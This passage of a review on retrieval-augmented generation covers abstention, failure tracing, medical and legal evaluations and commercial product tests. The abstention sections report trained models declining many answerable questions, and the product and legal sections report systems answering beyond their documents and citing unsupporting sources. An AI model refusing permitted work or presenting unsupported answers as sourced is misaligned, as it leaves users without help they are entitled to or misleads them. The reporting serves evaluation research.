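| Qwen3-30B Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
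| The same, after training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The unchanged models detected the missing premise in about half of the cases, but abstained in only about 40% of those. Otherwise, they tended to assume a value for it and continue. The trained versions first had to write whether the question was answerable, and stop if it was not. Training rewarded them for a correct verdict and for acting on it.

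After training, the model abstained nearly every time it detected a gap, so the remaining failures were gaps it did not detect. The Qwen model still missed the gap in 27% of the questions, no better than with the prompt alone. Training also shortened the average response to these questions from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350.

### What abstaining costs in correct answers

This kind of training also makes models decline questions they could have answered. On complete questions, the share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. Gu and colleagues consider this drop acceptable where an unsupported answer does more harm than a refusal.

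The losses were much larger in DeclineCraft, where Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The table compares each model with the one it was trained from, all using single-shot retrieval.

| Trained model | Correct abstention, before and after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before and after | Answerable questions attempted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
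| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 49.1% → 44.9% | 73.1% |

Trust-Align 3B declined to answer 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The search had failed to find the relevant chunk for at most 63 of these, so the model declined at least 332 questions even though that chunk was in its prompt. Abstain-R1 lost far less accuracy, but much of its improvement at abstaining came from its prompt, since the untrained model already abstained correctly 75.7% of the time with the same prompt.

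Declining can still be the better choice for a weak model. On the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, the model it started from had an accuracy of about 43%, well below the 80% threshold for a penalty of 4, so declining would have scored better than answering. But the technician would then have to look up more than half of the answerable questions herself.

A better model can avoid much of this drawback. Without special training, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used this model to check the questions and help grade the answers.

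In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) also found that models differ in how often they decline answerable questions. They wrote 54 answerable questions about invented companies and products, and 60 that called for abstention. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly most often, on 95% of the 60 in Japanese and 97% in English translation. But it also declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English. GPT-5 abstained correctly on 90% and 93%, and declined only 2 and 5 answerable questions. A plant whose staff work in two languages would have to test its system in both.

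### Finding the stage that failed

A technician who sees a wrong answer can't tell whether the search, the prompt or the model caused it. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, recorded what happened at each stage for 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. Retrieval fails when the search returns nothing from the right passage. Context packing, which fits the retrieved chunks into the prompt, fails when the answer does not reach the final prompt. Generation fails when the answer is in the prompt but the model still gets it wrong.

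Before the search, the program deleted fragments of 20 tokens or fewer. With chunks of 80 tokens, this removed or split the answers to 23 of the 500 questions, compared with only 3 for chunks of 140 tokens. Such a filter could delete a warning about residual pressure if it appeared in a short last line.

Subtracting the reported averages from one another gives a rough picture of where the questions went wrong:

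| Chunks retrieved | Right passage not found | Lost before the prompt | In the prompt, but answer wrong | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.4% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 2.9% | 37.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

These figures are based on the assumption that every correct answer came from the prompt, and a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. Even so, the trend is clear. Retrieving five chunks instead of three found the right passage for another 5.6% of questions, but the share of correct answers fell by 11.4 points because generation failed more often.

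This effect may have been larger because of the language model. Muthyam used flan-t5-base, a small model, and limited its input to 512 tokens. With five chunks, the average prompt had 470 tokens, so many prompts were probably over the limit. The question came after the passages, so if the software cut long prompts at the end, as is usual, it removed part of the question.

The newer models tested in DeclineCraft did not have this problem. In eight of them, going from five chunks to ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.2% but lowered correct abstention from 52.4% to 49.9%. The extra text hurt performance on the unanswerable questions, which a test with only answerable questions would have missed.

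The plant can trace its own errors by storing the retrieved chunks and the final prompt with each answer. If the page on compressor 3 was in the prompt and the model still wrote two minutes instead of ten, improving the search won't correct the mistake. A better reranker also won't help if the page was never in the collection.

### From game questions to emergencies

Minecraft is useful for this research because its wiki records when each fact first appeared, so researchers can create a gap in the information available to a system and know that the gap is real. Such experiments can reveal ways a system fails and compare designs on the same questions. They can't provide an error rate for an industrial plant, because their documents are public, most of their answers are short, and nobody working with dangerous equipment is waiting for the result.

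Removing the opening scene from DeclineCraft's questions raised correct abstention in all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. With the scene included, the search often returned familiar passages about the scene and nothing about the missing fact. The same could happen when a technician under pressure describes an alarm, a smell of hot oil and a rattling noise before asking her question, because those details also give the search more to match.

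Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on the last question of a long conversation when all the earlier questions had answers. An emergency may well follow a shift of routine questions that the system answered without difficulty. Starting a new conversation for each incident might help, though the researchers did not test this.

A plant could use the DeclineCraft method on its own documents. Before loading the manual for a new machine, engineers could write questions from it and ask them of the existing system, which should decline them all. They could repeat the test during an emergency drill, with an alarm sounding and several people asking at once. Even if the system correctly declined 300 independent questions in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

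## Expert grading of medical answers with and without retrieval

In most of the experiments so far, a text match or another language model decided whether an answer was right. That works for a fact such as the armor points of an item in a game. But a medical answer can run to several paragraphs and omit a warning the patient needs, even if every sentence is true. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, therefore had 18 people with medical training check the answers, the retrieved passages and the references the models cited. They have since revised the study and added newer models.

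### Eighteen graders and 1,924 required facts

Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 responses. From an expert's answer to each question, the researchers derived a list of "must-have statements", the facts an adequate answer has to contain. There were 1,924 in total, or nearly ten per question. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected these statements from longer explanations. A medical student who sorted a sample of 293 statements agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

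With retrieval, the models received the 16 passages closest to the question. The passages came from a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks and clinical guidelines from nine organizations. Nine medical students compared every passage with every required fact and matched the models' references to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in the responses was true and whether each required fact appeared. They did not know which model had written a response or whether the model had used retrieval.

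The graders made 80,482 judgments, but on only 200 questions and two models. A second person repeated a sample of the judgments, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.93 for matching references to passages, 0.76 for the relevance of passages and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was true. Small differences in factual accuracy are therefore somewhat uncertain.

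### Where the evidence went missing

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none did. This is a looser standard than sufficient context, because partial support for a single fact was enough. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts: 53.6% for the patients' questions and 27.8% for the exam questions. An exam question describes a case, and the passage that distinguishes one disease from another may not resemble that description. A passage can also resemble a question without being relevant to it. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this in its answer.

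The models then made poor use of the relevant passages they did receive. GPT-4o cited about half of them and Llama about a quarter. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were relevant. No retrieved passage matched 11% of GPT-4o's references or 35% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

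Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's responses in which every checked statement was true fell from 68% to 62% (136 responses to 124). Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. This measure magnifies small changes, because responses contained about 20 checked statements on average and a single false one was enough to fail. The share of individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Llama's coverage of the required facts fell by 5.3 points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

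To trace these errors, Kim and colleagues linked each statement to the reference beside it. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were true, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. In one response, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose to examine how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose is safe.

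To study omissions, the researchers grouped the required facts by what had happened to the supporting evidence. They compared how completely the same model covered the same facts with and without retrieval, giving half credit for partial coverage.

| Evidence for the required fact | GPT-4o: coverage without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
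| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, the models sometimes omitted it, even though they had included it in their closed-book answers. Readers would have trouble noticing the omission because the answer reads smoothly and includes references.

The middle row is harder to interpret. An answer that leaves out a fact doesn't need to cite the passage supporting that fact, so the missing citation may result from the omission rather than cause it. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because the search finished before the model wrote anything.

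### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried one remedy for each fault. To find more of the evidence, the model first writes an answer and its reasoning without retrieval, and the system searches with that text instead of the question. If that text names a particular disease, the search can find passages that mention it. To remove irrelevant passages, a filter checks the 256 best matches and keeps at most 32. If it rejects all of them, the model answers without retrieval. The researchers trained the filter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the students' relevance judgments.

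They tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical question sets, none of which they had used to find the faults or train the filter. The last column is the difference between repaired retrieval and no retrieval, calculated before rounding.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | +6.6 |
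| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The repairs improved every model's accuracy compared with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval. On 1,278 cases published in the medical journal JAMA, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repairs brought it back to 84.4%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5 points on the same cases with repaired retrieval.

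Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information that textbooks and published articles could add, while an irrelevant passage can still lead them to wrong answers. This explanation would not apply to private documents such as a hospital's own protocols, a patient's record or the manuals for compressor 3. The test questions contain little such material, so the results don't rule out a large benefit from retrieving it.

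The repaired search also has faults. In one case about a child, the model's first answer favored parvovirus infection. The search then looked for evidence about parvovirus and found none for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Medical graders checked 27 of the JAMA cases and found that 36% of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant. The repaired search found no relevant passage among its top eight in 6 of those cases, compared with 5 for the ordinary search.

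The repairs would also lengthen the wait. The search can't start until the model has written a complete first answer, and the filter must then assess 256 passages. The filter alone would add about 5 seconds if it took 20 milliseconds per passage, roughly what the lighter reranker in the Swiss newspaper archive needed.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

Other medical studies have found a clear benefit. A 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, which Kim and colleagues cite, compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 in favor of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval, this would mean answering about 76% correctly with it.

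This pooled result is an average over studies that differ in their tasks, models and document collections. Its confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known, not the range of results to expect from a new system. Kim and colleagues' own results vary far more than that interval. Ordinary retrieval gave an odds ratio of about 1.4 when Llama 3.1 8B named its most likely diagnosis for 2,019 dermatology consultations, and about 0.7 when GPT-5.4 answered the JAMA cases. The pooled studies also tested older models than GPT-5.4. In a 2026 scoping review, Wu notes that evaluation methods for medical retrieval systems differ so much that it is hard to compare results or judge whether a system is ready for clinical use.

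Li and Zhu (2026), in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, measured time as well as accuracy. Compared with the same model without retrieval, their best pipeline raised the score from 37.8 to 47.5, a relative increase of 25.6%, and the average wait from 10.8 to 14.3 seconds, a relative increase of 32.4%. The model was Llama 2 13B, which dates from 2023, and only one of the three tests was entirely medical. On that test, a set of questions about biomedical research, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.9%.

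The variations they tried explain where the extra time went:

| Setting | Average score | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 37.8 | 10.8 s |
| Best pipeline | 47.5 | 14.3 s |
| Same, but retrieving for every question | 46.5 | 20.7 s |
| Same, but searching with the user's own question | 43.5 | 11.0 s |
| Same, but answering without written reasoning | 42.8 | 3.7 s |

The best pipeline uses a small classifier to decide whether a question needs retrieval, so its average of 14.3 seconds includes many questions that skipped the search. A question that does trigger a search should take closer to 20.7 seconds, nearly twice as long as without retrieval. The classifier was right only about 64% of the time. Because only 17.9% of the questions in its data needed retrieval by Li and Zhu's definition, a rule that never retrieved would have been right more often, but it would have lost the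 benefit of retrieval.

Like the repaired pipeline of Kim and colleagues, this one drafts an answer before it searches. Searching with the user's question instead saved 3.3 seconds but lowered the score by 4 points. Retrieval with a direct answer, shown in the last row, is the most useful option for someone with a deadline. It scored higher than no retrieval and took about a third of the time, presumably because the model wrote much less.

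*Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) presents 24,300 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for US ambulance crews. Without retrieval, the small model Qwen3 4B answered 72.4% of the publicly available test questions correctly. Retrieval from emergency-care teaching materials and records of real ambulance calls raised this to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 81.0% when a classifier first predicted each question's subject, such as trauma or airway care, and the system used the prediction to narrow the search and guide the model's reasoning.

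The benefit of retrieval depended a good deal on what the system searched. On a second set of questions, from subscription websites, the teaching materials raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.0%, while the ambulance records alone made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered more than either source. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% on the public questions without retrieval, over 10 points above the small model's best result. The experiments tested retrieval only with smaller models, so they don't show whether it would have helped o3.

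Ge and colleagues also ran their models through a simulated certification exam with a time limit of two and a half hours. The larger Qwen3 32B passed at all four levels without retrieval in 22 to 29 minutes. With retrieval and the expert prompts, it again passed all four, mostly with higher scores, but took 75 to 125 minutes. At the paramedic level, the highest, the expert prompts alone gave 89.0% accuracy in 57 minutes. Adding retrieval gave 83.9% in 125 minutes with one search method and 88.0% in 99 minutes with another. Each question depends on the previous answers, so the questions differ between runs and small differences in accuracy mean little.

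The difference in time is too large to dismiss in this way. The exam has between 80 and 150 questions, so the slowest run took at least 50 seconds per question and the plain model took at most 22. Either speed is acceptable in an exam, but a crew treating a patient who has stopped breathing could not wait 50 seconds for advice and would have no list of answers to choose from.

### Errors that no document can correct

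A model can draw the wrong conclusion even when retrieval gives it the right facts. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that search and step-by-step reasoning both reduced hallucinations but left a considerable number. Physicians examined models' responses to published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the models put events in order, interpreted laboratory results and suggested diagnoses. In the revised version of the study, 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty reasoning about causes or time.

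If that share is right, supplying missing knowledge could correct at most 28 to 36 of every 100 remaining errors. When a model puts a patient's symptoms in the wrong order, the case report is already in its prompt, and another document about the disease won't supply the dates. The share probably depends on the task, because ordering events and suggesting diagnoses require a lot of reasoning, while looking up a drug's maximum dose mainly requires finding the right page.

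The technician could get the same kind of error. Suppose the manual requires a ten-minute wait after the vent valve opens, but the model's answer counts the ten minutes from when the compressor stops. Even though the page was in the prompt and the answer cites it correctly, she may open the casing several minutes too early unless she reads the page herself.

### When a clinician has no time to check

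The US exemption from device regulation for software that advises clinicians depends partly on whether the user can review the advice independently. The exemption comes from a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act. The current guidance, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, describes four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information that clinicians ordinarily discuss, and it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. Finally, it must allow the professional to review its advice independently, which is meant to keep them from relying primarily on the software.

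In the FDA's view, time-critical software fails this last condition. The agency previously considered urgency under the third condition. Covington reports that this change does not alter the agency's overall approach, but it makes the reasoning clearer because the stated problem is now the time a person needs to check.

The guidance connects this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. According to the FDA, the bias grows in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information.

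In the guidance's examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain, but it does oversee one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. It similarly distinguishes a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the year after a lung transplant from one that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements in order to trigger immediate treatment. Software that the FDA oversees is still allowed, but its maker has to meet the requirements for a medical device. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so it would probably not extend to a first-aid system on a bystander's phone.

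A list of references doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4o gave about five references per response, and more than half of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. A doctor who spent a minute on each reference would need about five minutes to find out which ones supported the advice. That is reasonable before prescribing a long-term drug but impossible during a resuscitation. A faster model would hardly help, because reading the sources takes most of the time.

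### From graded answers to patients

Expert graders can tell whether an answer is true and complete, but not whether a patient would have been better off, because a doctor may ignore a correct answer or recognize a wrong one. Kim and colleagues cite a randomized trial of diagnosis with help from a language model as evidence that better output does not necessarily lead clinicians to better decisions.

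The grading also weighted all required facts equally, so omitting a dangerous drug interaction lowered a response's score as much as omitting any other must-have statement. The graders worked from text, without seeing patients, and the time the model took to write an answer did not affect its grade.

In a part of the study closer to clinical practice, two dermatology residents reviewed the diagnoses that Llama 3.1 8B had suggested for 40 real consultations, without knowing which method had produced them. A senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The top three suggestions included an appropriate diagnosis in 85% of cases with repaired retrieval, 75% with ordinary retrieval and 72.5% with none. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. Under each method, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases (15%), and the true rate could plausibly be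 anywhere from 7% to 29%.

Those consultations took place between 2014 and 2023, so the model's suggestions could not have helped or harmed the patients. To find out whether retrieval benefits patients, researchers would need to compare clinicians who use the system during their work with clinicians who do not, and record delays, decisions and patient outcomes. If engineers grade the plant's shutdown procedures at a desk, their evidence has the same gap. They can confirm that the answer includes the ten-minute wait, but not that a technician beside an overheating compressor will read that far.

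## Tests of commercial products

A plant or hospital may well buy its system instead of building one. The vendor then decides how the search works, what the prompt contains and when the system declines to answer, and the buyer can only ask the system questions and examine its answers. Researchers who test such products are limited in much the same way.

### A thousand questions, eighteen without an answer

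In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai on 1,000 short factual questions. They collected one web page for each question, uploaded the same pages to all three products and asked every question three times. For comparison, they gave the questions without any documents to GPT-5.4, the model inside OpenAI's product. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

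By accident, the pages collected for 18 of the questions did not contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as a test of abstention and counted any answer to them as a failure, even if it was true.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | Median wait | Slowest 10% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 9.2 s | 12.7 s |
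| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 12.4 s | 14.8 s |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 7.0 s | 19.1 s |
| GPT-5.4, closed-book | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable | 3.0 s | 4.7 s |

Retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%. The benefit was much smaller in the medical tests in the previous section, where the search often missed the evidence. Here, 98% of the questions had a page containing the answer. The makers of the question set also looked for facts that language models tend to get wrong.

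All three products were right at least 97% of the time when they answered. They differed far more in how they handled missing answers. Google's product answered in 53 of its 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were true, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. More of these answers would probably be false with a plant's private manuals, but the researchers did not test private documents.

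Google's product answered nearly every question, which lowered its score only slightly because so few questions lacked an answer. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.86 for OpenAI's product and 0.77 for CustomGPT.ai, which also declined about 10% of the questions it could have answered. The paper's counts imply that CustomGPT.ai would outscore Google's product if more than about 2.6% of the questions had no answer, compared with 1.8% in the test.

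Median waiting times are not enough to choose a product for a ten-second deadline. CustomGPT.ai had the shortest median, but its slowest answers took longer than those of the other two products. None of the three would have met the deadline 90% of the time. OpenAI's product took three times as long as the same model without documents, though the test can't show which stage caused the delay.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They published their code and records, and their product did not get the best result on their main score. It did answer the fewest of the 18 questions, but its lead over OpenAI's product was only one question, with three answered instead of four.

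The products also received different instructions. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to answer from the documents and gave them a phrase for declining, but discovered only after the test that CustomGPT.ai's product had not received this instruction. CustomGPT.ai's product still declined most often, while Google's answered nearly everything. Google's product also ran one of the company's faster, cheaper models, because the researchers' account allowed too few requests to the stronger one.

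With 54 trials per product, the 95% ranges are wide: 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai, 13% to 35% for OpenAI and 90% to nearly 100% for Google. If repeats of a question always give the same result, three failures among 18 questions are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 39%. The test shows that Google's product behaved differently from the other two, but not how those two rank.

### Legal research tools in 2024

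Vendors of legal research tools promoted retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and in early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the results describe early versions of the products.

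The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader agreed with 85% of their verdicts in a sample of 48.

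The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. A true statement that cited the wrong case was therefore a hallucination. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a true answer without citing a source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
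| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated in 43% of its responses to the same questions, according to a chart from the study reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). But the Practical Law tool's rate was low in large part because it declined to answer so often. Excluding incomplete responses, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21% of the time and both Thomson Reuters tools about 45%. Magesh and colleagues found that when the Thomson Reuters tools did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

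The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved cases looked relevant. In one answer, Westlaw's tool generated the false claim that a court had recognized players' ownership of digital goods in an online game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's operator.

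### Replies from the vendors, and later tests

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only the Practical Law tool from Thomson Reuters. The company objected that the researchers should have used its Westlaw tool for such questions instead, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests from the researchers for access to it. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the Practical Law one.

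In its reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which used hundreds of customers' questions and had two lawyers grade each answer. It suggested that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. This may be true, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday work. But the company's reply includes neither its questions nor the graded answers, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gap between 42% and 90% comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

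LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection", and that it had already released a second generation of the product. A link to a real case fulfills that promise even if the case contradicts the answer. Part of the dispute is about the word "hallucination". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, written for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) prefers "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only an invented source.

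LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the study with caution, because both companies have since released new products. Later tests use other kinds of questions, so they can't show whether the 2024 rates have fallen.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, though the legal products did better on the quality of their sources. On the overall score, all four beat lawyers who worked without generative AI. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published results may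 overrepresent the better products.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the Westlaw and Lexis+ AI tools that compare laws across US states, using 1,647 true-or-false questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI's 64%, while answering "true" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "true" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's tool found 29% of the provisions.

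Some of these researchers had helped build a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found that many came from gaps in the government survey used as the answer key, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' errors, so those tools' true accuracy may be somewhat higher than reported. The share of true-or-false questions answered wrongly isn't comparable with the hallucination rates from 2024.

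### When a citation makes a wrong answer more convincing

In the 2024 test, Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching a driver's car and cited *People v. Lopez*, a California case that overturned the rule. The case is real and on the right subject, so a lawyer has to read it to discover that the answer is wrong. An invented case is easier to catch, because a search for it finds nothing.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes that tests check whether the source cited for each important claim supports it for the relevant place and date.

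Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that retrieval can reduce hallucination and still increase misplaced confidence. In one form of this, which they call "legitimacy laundering", a conclusion seems authoritative because it cites a retrieved document, even though the cited passage doesn't justify it. For example, a link to the manufacturer's manual would make a ten-minute wait look official even if the linked page was about compressor 2.

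The paper presents an argument but no new measurements. The studies it cites found that people often accept incorrect recommendations from AI systems and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. These findings make the argument plausible, since a citation, like an explanation, gives people a reason to believe an answer. But people may treat a link differently from an explanation. A direct test would compare how often people accept the same wrong answers with and without citations.

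The three-product test suggests that the presence of a source hardly helps anyone recognize a wrong answer. Excluding the 18 questions without an answer, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Google's product gave 70. Retrieved sources accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Google's. OpenAI's product does not report this information. These percentages are high because most answers came with sources. Google's product attached retrieved text to nearly every reply, right or wrong, and CustomGPT.ai usually declined to answer when its search found nothing.

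According to do Rosario and colleagues, most wrong answers arise when the search returns text that doesn't settle the question and the model answers anyway. Their main test recorded only whether there were sources, not whether they contained the answer. In earlier trial runs, they checked the text and found the correct answer there in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures.

Good experiences can add to users' confidence. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people come to rely on a system faster than its record justifies, because serious errors are too rare to correct their impression of it. If 97.5% of a product's answers are right and its errors are independent, a technician who carefully checks her first ten answers has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. She might reasonably stop checking then, although the eleventh answer is as likely to be wrong as the first was.

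Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passage behind each claim, with its date, and displaying sources that disagree. For the technician, this could mean a picture of the manual page beside the answer, with the machine's name visible, so she could notice in a second or two that the page is about compressor 2.

### Closed products that keep changing

In a laboratory, researchers can replace one component of a system and keep the rest. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four language models. When GPT-5 answered questions about the EU's data protection law, 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim with keyword search, and 36% did with vector similarity search.

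The paper's exact rates are doubtful. For the keyword system on a civil code, it reports that 17% of answers had a contradicted claim but only 8% had an unsupported or contradicted one, which is impossible if the first group is part of the second. Still, the experiment could compare the two search methods directly, which outsiders cannot do with LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products because they cannot replace the search in them.

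Product tests can reveal behavior that a researcher would be unlikely to build into an experiment. Afane and colleagues repeated 24 questions to Lexis+ AI, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and 12 of the answers changed. In the 2024 study, Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing its answer and leaves out any case marked as no longer good law. If so, the filter meant to protect lawyers from bad sources also removes the citation that would have shown them the error.

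The results of such tests go out of date quickly because vendors can replace the model, the search or the instructions at any time. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it, and their paper appeared in a journal about a year after most of the tests. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of how lawyers can judge AI tools, found that evaluations appear slowly while the products change rapidly, and that each evaluation measures a different task. If testers publish their questions, a vendor can correct those particular answers without improving the product, so Magesh and colleagues kept half of theirs private.

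Do Rosario and colleagues fixed the model version in each product and confirmed it at the start of every run. A plant could ask for the same in its contract, along with notice before any change and time to repeat its own tests. Otherwise, its engineers may learn of an update only when the system starts answering questions about compressor 3 that it used to decline.

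## Prototypes for cockpits, factories, first aid and vehicles

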